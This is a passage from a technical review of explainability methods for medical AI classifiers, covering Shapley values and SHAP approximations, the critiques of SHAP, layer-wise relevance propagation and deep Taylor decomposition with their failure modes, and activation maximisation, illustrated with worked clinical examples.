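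Most software uses a sample of the training data as the reference, and this sample may not resemble the patients a doctor sees. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a patient in a public heart disease dataset whose contributions add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which they report as a risk about 36% lower than that of the "average" patient. This means the average predicted risk was about 53%. That may be a reasonable reference for people hospitals have selected for cardiac tests, but it would be a strange one in general practice. Compared with general practice patients, someone with the same data might have mostly positive contributions.

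The choice is even harder for images, where a common reference is an all-zero (black) image. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), Geiger, Wagner and colleagues show why this can fail in medicine. They study Integrated Gradients, a method related to Shapley values. It moves in a straight line from the reference image to the patient's image, averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

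One example is manometry, which records pressure along the gullet. In some disorders the normal pressure wave is missing, so the recording has low values where the wave should be. The zero reference looks the same there. Because the recording and the reference barely differ in that region, its attribution is close to zero, even though it shows the disease.

Geiger and colleagues propose that a reference should be, in effect, a healthy version of the same patient. It should give the classifier little evidence of the disease, look like a real medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. They generate such references in two ways. One compresses the patient's image into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy". The other adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering the result towards healthy examples, without using the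 classifier. They report that, on three medical datasets, these references gave more faithful attributions than zeros, blurred images, noise or a sample of training images.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that with a perfect healthy version as reference, every pixel outside the diseased region gets an attribution of zero. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an unchanged pixel has a difference of zero. A zero attribution can also hide a fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the hospital marker in the corner of a chest X-ray. If the generated image keeps the marker, the marker gets an attribution of zero and the heat map highlights the lungs. Checking the first condition offers some protection, because the classifier would still find disease in the generated image. There is less evidence for tables of patient data. They cite one earlier study that used such references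 for medical records, and note that it did not compare them with other references.

### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP work

The formula needs v(S) for every set of features. The seven features in the Berlin study form 128 sets, which is manageable, but the 46 features in the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues form about 70 trillion.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), together with an approximation called KernelSHAP that works for any classifier. For one patient, it goes through these steps:

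1. Choose a background sample, such as 100 patients from the training data.
2. Pick a set of features that will keep the patient's values.
3. Copy the remaining features from each background patient in turn, run the classifier on each of the 100 mixed records, and average the predictions to get v(S).
4. Repeat this for many sets.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in the set. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

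The regression must reproduce v exactly for the empty set and the full set. Every other set S has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With seven features, a set of one has a weight of 0.143 and a set of three has a weight of 0.014. These weights make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values if the software tries every set. In the bleeding example, the two coefficients must add up to 35, while the regression tries to keep them near 10 and 5, the effects of A and B alone. It misses both by the same amount and arrives at 20 and 15.

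With seven features and 100 background patients, trying every set takes about 12,700 predictions for one patient. With 46 features, the software can try only a sample of sets, so the values contain random error and may differ slightly between runs. KernelSHAP in its usual form follows the marginal rule, because step 3 copies features without checking whether they fit the patient's other values.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. A tree is a series of questions leading to an end point, or leaf, that gives a prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues described the method in *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020). The original version follows the patient's branch when a question concerns a feature in S. When the feature is missing from S, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training patients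 who took each one.

Suppose a tree for the bleeding example splits first on kidney function and then on the drug. A fifth of the training patients have poor kidney function, and half the patients in each kidney-function group take the drug. With no features available, v is 16.5%. With only A available, it is the average of 20% and 45%, or 32.5%. With only B available, it is four fifths of 15% plus one fifth of 45%, or 21%. The Shapley values are 20 points for A and 8.5 for B. B's value is lower than before because the reference is now the training population, half of which takes the drug.

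Working through every set in this way would be slow for a large tree. TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each node. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. The algorithm then adds up the values from all the trees, which additivity permits. A second version compares the patient with one background patient at a time and averages the results, which gives exact marginal values for the chosen background sample. In many boosted-tree models, the sum of the trees is a log-odds score, so the contributions are in log-odds unless the software converts them.

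Approximate Shapley values can be inaccurate. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's output with exact values for a type of classifier that allows exact calculation. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order. Some of the disagreement may not come from the approximation, because the exact values were calculated by assuming that every combination of feature values was equally common.

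### From single patients to a global ranking

Analysts must average the absolute Shapley values to rank features across all patients. If blood pressure adds 10 points for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the others, its signed average is zero, although it moves every prediction by 10 points. A beeswarm plot shows more detail, with one dot for each patient and feature, coloured by whether the feature's value is high or low.

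The ranking measures how much each feature changes the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If a classifier relied on patients' record numbers, the record number could rank near the top even if it made predictions for new patients worse. The ranking also depends on every choice described above. For example, if L1 and L2 share their credit under the conditional rule, each may rank below features that matter less than the laboratory result they both record.

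### Different models with the same values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises that last problem, among others. Suppose a laboratory result contributes 20 points and age, which is unrelated to it, contributes 15. If the hospital adds a second copy of the result to its table, the conditional values become 10, 10 and 15, and age now ranks first although no prediction has changed. An analyst who notices the duplication can treat the two copies as one feature. Partial duplication, such as several blood tests that all reflect kidney function, is harder to deal with because it is not obvious how closely related features must be to count as one.

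Kumar and colleagues also argue that neither rule for missing features is satisfactory, because the marginal rule depends on unrealistic patients and the conditional rule credits features that the model does not use. I see no general solution in the later literature, so the choice between the rules depends on the question being asked.

Their third objection concerns additivity. A list of contributions suits a model that adds up its features, but most opaque classifiers do more than add. Two invented models make this concrete:

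| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10 and 10 points |
| Second model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10 and 10 points |

Suppose two models both predict a 10% risk for a patient with neither feature A nor feature B, and a 30% risk for a patient with both. In the first model, each feature adds 10 points regardless of the other. In the second, neither has any effect without the other. Shapley values assign 10 points to each feature in both models, but removing B lowers the predicted risk to 20% in the first and to 10% in the second. Any method that gives one number per feature has the same limitation. Analysts can report interactions separately, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,035 for 46 features.

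### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

In a simple but unrealistic example, an alarm sounds if a patient is untreated and exactly one of three tests is positive. It stays silent for an untreated patient with three negative tests, and would also stay silent if she were treated. Even so, her treatment status has a Shapley value of 0.17, larger in magnitude than the −0.12 of each test. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses this as its main example, without the medical labels.

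Their criticism rests on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees the prediction if fixing those features at the patient's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an explanation if removing any feature from it would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation. Here the only explanation is the set of three negative tests, so treatment status is irrelevant.

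The Shapley value is still correct, but it answers a different question from the logical definition. If all combinations are equally common, the alarm sounds in 3 cases out of 16 overall and in 3 out of 8 among untreated patients. Learning that the patient is untreated therefore makes an alarm more likely on average, unless all three test results are already known. The Shapley value averages this change over every state of partial knowledge, while the logical definition concerns what information would be enough to determine the output.

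Both questions are sensible, but people who read "importance" on a SHAP plot may well have the second in mind. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an influential 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko claimed that a feature with no influence on the prediction would receive a contribution of zero. That claim does not hold under the logical definition of influence.

To find out how often Shapley values fail, they checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. This happened for about 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Most of these functions are also nothing like a clinical classifier. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) later proved that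 such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. The problem is therefore not confined to tiny examples, but the proof doesn't show how common it is in models trained on patient data.

Much of the reply to this criticism has come from the critics' own later work. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) states that "misleading" means conflicting with their definition of relevance. *The Explanation Game* (2025) still advises against using existing SHAP scores where rigour is paramount, but it keeps Shapley's formula and replaces v. The simplest replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the silent alarm, treatment status then gets zero and each test gets a third.

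*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database theory, accepts the criticism but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they're right, a score that always gives irrelevant features zero can't be computed quickly in general.

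The definition also fits an alarm better than a predicted risk. In a logistic regression, changing almost any feature changes the predicted probability, so if the explanation has to guarantee a risk of exactly 60%, almost every feature is relevant. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs by treating similar enough outputs as the same. Someone then has to decide whether 57% is similar enough to 60%, and that decision can change which features are relevant.

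### What a local attribution can reveal about a model

As the case of the 43-year-old heart patient showed, an attribution for age may not show how the predicted risk changes with age. This is true even in a model whose only feature is age, where the Shapley value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If a 70-year-old has a predicted risk of 40% and the average is 30%, age gets 10 percentage points. The attribution is the same whether the predicted risk rises steadily through age 70 or peaks at 68 and then falls, as long as it is 40% at 70 and averages 30% overall.

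*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves results about this kind of ambiguity for methods whose contributions add up to the difference in output and which satisfy a form of additivity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorems describe the worst case within a class of models, and a stroke classifier fitted to real patients may be much smoother. A doctor who wants to know whether a small increase in age would raise a patient's predicted risk can change the age and run the classifier again instead of relying on the attribution.

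Günther and colleagues ask more generally what anyone learns from a local explanation. They start with all the functions the classifier might be. The patient's prediction rules out those that give a different output, and the explanation rules out more. They call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set, measured by how well the functions in it could fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

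They conclude that current local explanations of complex models are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That seems too strong as a description of practice. An attribution could still help a doctor find the nurse's mistyped stroke score, even though it revealed little about how the classifier behaves for other patients. But their result is a reason not to use one patient's SHAP values to infer how the model works in general. Developers often limit the trees in a boosted model to a few levels, but this doesn't help much, because the sum of several hundred shallow trees is not itself a shallow tree.

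The post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods, arguing from experience that SHAP, permutation importance (the drop in accuracy after shuffling a feature) and plots of average effects usually give a coherent picture of the same model. The post acknowledges that its examples are anecdotal, and methods could agree because they share a weakness.

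Günther and colleagues suggest two ways to make an explanation informative. The developer could disclose limits on the model, such as how sharply its output can change, or provide an explanation that holds for all patients with similar feature values. For the 70-year-old, the second option might mean showing that the attribution barely changes for otherwise identical patients between 65 and 75. If age were the only feature, that would rule out a sharp peak in predicted risk at 68.

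## How deep Taylor decomposition builds a heat map, and what its mathematics guarantees

Unlike Shapley values, deep Taylor decomposition requires access to the inside of a neural network, but it is fast because it needs only one forward pass to compute the prediction and one backward pass to divide it among the pixels. The backward pass comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

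A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In the networks described here, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, where the relevance equals the network's score for a class such as "pneumonia". It divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs, and so on down to the pixels. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it receives a share from each. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score.

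Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement, which many different rules satisfy. The simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, which is the input times its weight. This can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, the contributions sum to 0.1 and the inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule reduces these extremes by adding a small constant to the sum. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs receive 50 and −49.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

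The alpha-beta rule divides α times the neuron's relevance among the inputs with positive contributions, and −β times the relevance among those with negative contributions, where α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write β with the opposite sign.) The conservation requirement does not determine α, and researchers chose it by looking at the resulting heat maps. Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive the rule from calculus instead.

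### Expanding a prediction around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear formula. If f is the network's score, x is the patient's image and r is the chosen point, then

f(x) ≈ f(r) + s1(x1 − r1) + s2(x2 − r2) + … + sn(xn − rn)

where s1 is the slope of f with respect to the first pixel, measured at r. If f(r) is zero, r is called a root point, and the remaining terms divide the whole approximate score among the pixels. A pixel gets a large share if it differs between x and r and the score is sensitive to it.

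The root point therefore serves as the reference. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, for which a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. For a chest X-ray, it would be the same film without the pneumonia. If the score is in log-odds, the reference's score of zero means a predicted risk of 50%. SHAP instead usually compares a patient with the average of a sample.

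Finding such a point for a whole network is difficult, because the search may need many evaluations of the network and may fail. Bach and colleagues warn that the nearest root can look identical to the original image, because tiny changes to many pixels are sometimes enough to change a network's decision. The difference between the two images is then faint noise, which doesn't show a radiologist why the network made its decision. Moving in a straight line from the original towards an image of another class, and stopping where the score reaches zero, avoids this problem, but the resulting image is probably not realistic. Even with a good root point, the linear formula leaves out the curved part of the function, so the shares may not add up to the score.

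Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. A single neuron is simple enough that a formula gives its root point without a search. To test the idea, they trained a network on images of two handwritten digits to output 100 if either digit was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Expanding neuron by neuron preserved the full score and put most of the relevance on the digit between 0 and 3, while expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the score.

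### What a consistent heat map guarantees

Montavon and colleagues call a heat map conservative if the relevances of its pixels add up to the network's output score, and positive if no pixel has a negative relevance. A map with both properties is consistent. If the network detects no sign of a disease and gives a score of zero, a consistent map has to be blank. A map that is only conservative could still show positive and negative relevances that cancel out.

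Consistency is a weak guarantee, as Montavon and colleagues show with two methods that always produce consistent heat maps. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other gives the entire score to the first pixel. For an X-ray with a pneumonia score of 6, the first map would be uniform grey and the second would have a single bright dot in the corner. Neither would depend on how the network reached its score. The researchers conclude that nobody can write down every property a meaningful heat map should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

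For Shapley values, the axioms single out one formula once the analyst has fixed v. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that no comparable set of axioms exists for deep Taylor decomposition. Its derivation therefore matters much more than that of Shapley values.

Requiring positive maps also assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class, as Montavon and colleagues state. That may be reasonable for a photograph of a cat, but clinical predictions often combine evidence for and against a diagnosis.

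### Deriving the positive-weight rule

Take one neuron with inputs x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn and a bias b that is zero or negative. When its output R is positive,

R = x1w1 + x2w2 + … + xnwn + b

To reach a root point, start at the actual inputs and subtract a multiple t of some direction v until the output falls to zero. This happens when t equals R divided by v1w1 + … + vnwn. Input i has then changed by t × vi, and the slope for that input is wi, so the Taylor expansion gives

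relevance of input i = R × viwi / (v1w1 + v2w2 + … + vnwn)

The relevances add up to R whichever direction the analyst chooses. The choice of v determines how they are distributed.

Above the first layer, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons and can't be negative, so the root point shouldn't contain negative values either. The positive-weight rule, written z+, shrinks the inputs that have positive weights, all by the same percentage, and leaves the other inputs alone. If it shrank them all the way to zero, only negative contributions and the bias would remain, so the output must reach zero somewhere on the way. In the formula, vi is xi for a positive weight and 0 for a negative one, which gives

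relevance of input i = R × (positive contribution of input i) / (sum of all positive contributions)

This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so the derivation gives a reason for one of the settings that researchers had previously picked by eye.

The first layer needs different rules because its inputs are the patient's data. If these can be any real number, as with laboratory values rescaled to average zero, the w² rule uses the nearest root point. It gives each input a share of a neuron's relevance proportional to the squared weight connecting them, so the shares are the same for every patient. This is strange for an explanation of one patient's prediction, although explanations can still differ because different patients activate different neurons.

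Pixel values lie between a minimum l and a maximum h. The rule for bounded inputs moves pixels with positive weights towards l and pixels with negative weights towards h, so that the root point stays within this range. A pixel's relevance is proportional to wi(xi − l) if its weight is positive and to wi(xi − h) if its weight is negative, and neither expression can be below zero.

### A protective feature disappears

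An invented neuron has inputs of 2, 1 and 1, weights of 1, −1 and 0.5, and no bias. Multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of 2, −1 and 0.5, which add up to an output of 1.5. The positive contributions total 2.5. The z+ rule therefore gives the first input 2/2.5 of the output, or 1.2, and the third input 0.5/2.5, or 0.3. The second input gets nothing because its contribution is negative.

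A simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by the slope of the output. Here it gives 2, −1 and 0.5, the same values as the proportional LRP rule. The table adds the two first-layer rules, the second of which uses bounds of 0 and 2.

| Rule | Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| z+ | 0.8, 1, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
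| w² | 1.33, 1.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Bounded inputs | 1.14, 1.43, 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Each row adds up to 1.5, apart from rounding. The neuron could be a classifier for poor outcome after a stroke, with stroke severity, prompt treatment and age as suitably scaled inputs. Without treatment, the output would be 2.5, so treatment lowered the score by 1. The z+ rule gives treatment a relevance of 0, the same as a feature that the classifier never used.

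Treatment gets zero relevance in the z+ row because the root point, the reference patient, has the same treatment value as the real patient, 1, so treatment can't account for any difference between them. The w² rule compares the patient with someone who received more treatment, and the shortfall counts towards the high score. All four rows are calculated correctly, but a doctor who saw only the relevances might conclude that treatment lowered the risk, made no difference or raised it.

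### From one neuron to a deep network

The derivation is simplest for a network with one layer of neurons whose outputs are added up, because each neuron's relevance then equals its output, which is a known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on all the layers above it, so it isn't obvious which function to expand.

Montavon and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to train a small extra model that predicts each neuron's relevance from the layer below, and to decompose that model. The second, which they applied to large networks, needs no training. If the z+ rule has already been applied to the layer above, a neuron's relevance equals its output multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the network. They treat this factor as a constant, so the problem resembles the one-layer case and they can apply the z+ rule at every layer except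 the first.

Positive biases don't fit the theory, but trained networks usually have them. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance. If the invented neuron had a bias of 0.5, its output would be 2. The bias would receive 0.33 and the real inputs would share the other 1.67, so the relevances of the features would no longer add up to the full score.

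They applied the method to two large networks trained on photographs and assessed the maps by eye. The maps covered whole objects, such as frogs and motorcycles, and left out most of the background. In a supplement, they report that other LRP settings gave sharper maps with less relevance on unimportant parts of the image, and they leave the reason to future work.

In a network with several layers, the z+ rule can make a protective feature look like a risk. In a simple example, severity is 3 and treatment is 1. One hidden neuron adds them and outputs 4, and a second passes on treatment alone and outputs 1. The final neuron subtracts twice the second output from the first, which gives 2, so the network computes severity minus treatment. The z+ rule assigns all of the 2 to the first hidden neuron, because the second has a negative weight, and then divides it three to one between severity and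 treatment. Treatment receives a relevance of +0.5, although it lowered the score by 1.

A developer might try to recover protective features by explaining the network's output for "good outcome" instead. This can work only if explaining a different output produces a different heat map.

### Maps that barely depend on the diagnosis

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that z+ maps hardly change when the explained class changes. On a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the map for "Persian cat" was nearly indistinguishable from the map for "King Charles spaniel". Similarly, a chest X-ray with signs of both pneumonia and heart failure could produce almost the same heat map for each condition.

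The cause is repeated mixing. Under the z+ rule, each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in fixed, non-negative proportions for a given image. Consider a network with two neurons in every layer. Each upper neuron on the left passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while each neuron on the right passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. One map starts with all its relevance on the left and the other with all of it on the right:

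| Layers passed | Left neuron's share, first map | Left neuron's share, second map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the two maps are almost the same. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as their number grows. Multiplying any list of relevances by a rank-one matrix gives the same pattern, up to its overall size and sign. Software usually rescales a heat map before displaying it, which removes the difference in size.

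The proportions still depend on the image and on the weights of the early layers, so the maps look sensible and follow the outlines of objects. The influence of the later layers, where the network decides between classes, fades.

The theorem applies to an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly the effect appears. They used 200 photographs and two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, maps from the affected methods scored very close to 1, and maps from the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods also produced similar maps after the researchers replaced the weights of later layers with random numbers.

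In another test, they started the backward pass from two random lists of relevances and measured the angle between the results. With the z+ rule, the results were almost parallel even in a small six-layer network, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. Alpha-beta rules with β above zero send some negative relevance, but the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. Convolutional layers slow the convergence because they combine only neighbouring parts of an image, but they don't prevent it.

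DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the image with a reference, did not converge. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence.

They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard photograph collections label one object per image, so few people asked for the map of a second class. The problem may matter less for some medical tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of heat maps for Alzheimer's classifiers, since local details of a brain scan can predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence. The problem is much worse for a classifier that has to choose among several diagnoses.

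### Problems with the root points

The mixing explains why the maps fail to change, but it doesn't show whether the theory behind them is sound, which Sixt and Landgraf examined three years later. A network of the kind described here computes a linear formula within each of many small regions of its input space, and switches formulas when a neuron turns on or off. The first-order expansion is exact inside a region, but outside it the slopes can be completely different and the error has no limit. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root point may lie, so it doesn't avoid the restriction that made whole-network root points hard to find.

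They then consider how to choose valid root points. If each layer's root point stays the same throughout a region, the layer-by-layer calculations reduce to the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. If that root point is zero and has no relevance itself, the result is gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient, so the decomposition gains nothing in this case.

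If the root points change with the input, their rate of change affects the calculation for the layer below. The theory places almost no restriction on that rate, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can therefore justify any explanation. The invented stroke neuron shows a simpler version of the problem. Its output is also zero at the point (2, 2.5, 1), where none of the inputs is negative. Expanding around this point assigns 0 to severity, 0 to age and the entire 1.5 to treatment, although treatment was the only feature that lowered the score.

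The rules used in practice include no check that a root point lies in the right region. To see how often it does, Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights, and calculated root points for 1,000 random inputs. If a root point is in the same region as the input, the network must have the same slopes at both points. Every root point should pass this test, but only 38.70% did under the gamma rule with gamma set to 1. This rule gives positive contributions extra weight and approaches z+ as gamma grows. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so comparing the two points could not explain any of the output. None of the four rules they tested reached 100% on the slope test.

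This network was tiny and untrained, so the percentages don't carry over to a trained medical classifier, though one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Smoother neurons would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add higher derivatives to the calculation, and nobody knows how these would behave. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. Their results don't invalidate the z+ rule's arithmetic, and a z+ map may still be useful if it passes a direct test of faithfulness. But the Taylor derivation is not a good reason to trust LRP maps, although researchers have cited it as one.

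### Replies and repairs

The main defence is that the maps work in practice. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), whose findings Sixt and Landgraf quote, tested heat maps on computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. A network answered questions about each scene, and the researchers knew which objects each question concerned. Maps made with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted those objects well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

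Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, against 93.3% in the original study. They then compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and maps for a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted areas, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with features from every pair of locations in the image before the final layers. The question can therefore affect the map even if the final layers cannot. If that is right, both groups' observations are correct. The maps highlighted the relevant object, but they would have looked the same if someone had altered the final layers to give another answer. This matters to a hospital that retrains only the last layers of an existing X-ray network for a new disease, because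 a z+ map could look reassuring without reflecting anything the network had learned about that disease.

Other researchers changed the propagation rules. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from a map for the chosen class. The resulting map depends more on the chosen class, but Sixt and colleagues object that it is the difference between two nearly identical maps, and that the underlying convergence remains.

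Composite LRP uses the proportional rule in the final, densely connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that these maps do change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf agree, but note that the final layers can only brighten or dim coarse blocks of the map. If the last convolutional layer divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, the map has 64 such blocks, and the detail within each stays fixed. On an X-ray, the emphasis could move from one lung to the other, but the map couldn't show that two diagnoses depend on different textures in the same spot. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite rule did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose later layers mix information from most of the image.

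*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than scores for the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations. On this reading, a map could help a developer notice that a network is using a hospital marker on an X-ray, but it would not tell a doctor whether a shadow counted for or against pneumonia.

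LRP has so many variants that readers learn little about how to interpret a study's heat maps from being told that it "used LRP". Sarpong and Commey include modified backward rules among the choices researchers need to report, because some of these rules fail tests in which the network's weights are randomised. They give the example of guided backpropagation, a related method.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further changes to the rules. Much of their computation consists of averaging information from different parts of the input, using attention weights that the network calculates from the same input. Each contribution is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the patient's data, whereas the z+ derivation assumes fixed weights. Sixt and Landgraf also note that the higher-order terms, which vanish in the simpler networks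 above, remain in transformers.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by treating the attention weights, and the scaling factors in layers that normalise the network's internal values, as constants during the backward pass. This restores conservation, but all the relevance then flows through the information being averaged and none through the attention weights. In a clinical note that reads "no history of stroke", the word "no" might matter mainly because it changes the attention weight on "stroke", and it could then receive too little relevance. Other variants also send part of the relevance back through the attention weights, which requires another rule for dividing a product's relevance between its two factors.

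## Activation maximisation and the patients or images it generates

Activation maximisation needs only a trained classifier and an output to maximise, whereas Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition also need a patient's data. For a classifier of tissue images, maximising the "malignant" score produces an artificial image with an extremely high score. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the technique in 2009. Many papers call it feature visualisation.

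### The objective and the search

The search looks for the input x that maximises

fc(x) − penalty(x)

where fc(x) is the network's score for class c, and the penalty is larger for inputs that the analyst considers unrealistic. To study a neuron inside the network, the analyst replaces fc with that neuron's output.

During training, the patients' data stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes, usually by gradient ascent:

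1. Choose a starting input, such as random noise, all zeros or a real image.
2. Calculate the slope of the objective with respect to every value in the input.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, or until the input hardly changes.

Suppose a classifier has one feature x, a laboratory result scaled so that the average patient has a value of 0, and its score is 4x − x². If the analyst adds a penalty of x², the objective is 4x − 2x² and its slope is 4 − 4x. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the search moves to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, and settles at 1. Without the penalty, it would settle at 2, where the classifier's score peaks.

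A real network's score can have many peaks, and gradient ascent usually climbs a nearby one, so different starting inputs can lead to different results. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that examines whether the technique works for medical images, repeats the search six times for each class with the same settings, so readers can see how much the images vary.

### Before or after the softmax

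A network that chooses among several classes first calculates a score for each one. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Maximising a class's score can give a different image from maximising its probability. Here are two invented images and a classifier with three classes:

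| | Malignant score | Benign score | Too little tissue score | Probability of malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 6 | 5 | 5 | 58% |
| Second image | 2 | −5 | −5 | 99.8% |

Maximising the score favours the first image, while maximising the probability favours the second, which has a lower malignant score but almost no evidence for the other classes. Maximising the probability is a reasonable way to find what separates malignant tissue from the alternatives, but the result may owe more to the absence of benign features than to the presence of malignant ones. This search also slows as the probability p approaches 1, because the slope of p with respect to the class's own score is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.002 when p is 99.8%.

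*How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, recommends maximising the class score before the softmax. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that this gave the most coherent and recognisable tissue images. The choice between score and probability matters less for a classifier with a single log-odds output, such as one for poor outcome after a stroke. The probability rises whenever the log-odds do, so the same input maximises both, although adding a penalty can change this.

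### Why the search produces noise, and what penalties add

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If changing each value by 0.01 in the right direction adds 0.00001 to the score, changing all of them adds about 1.5. The search can therefore raise the score a lot with a pattern too faint and fine for a person to interpret. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) points out that nothing in a simple search favours the gradual changes and similar neighbouring pixels of natural images. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), the results often resemble the noise in adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

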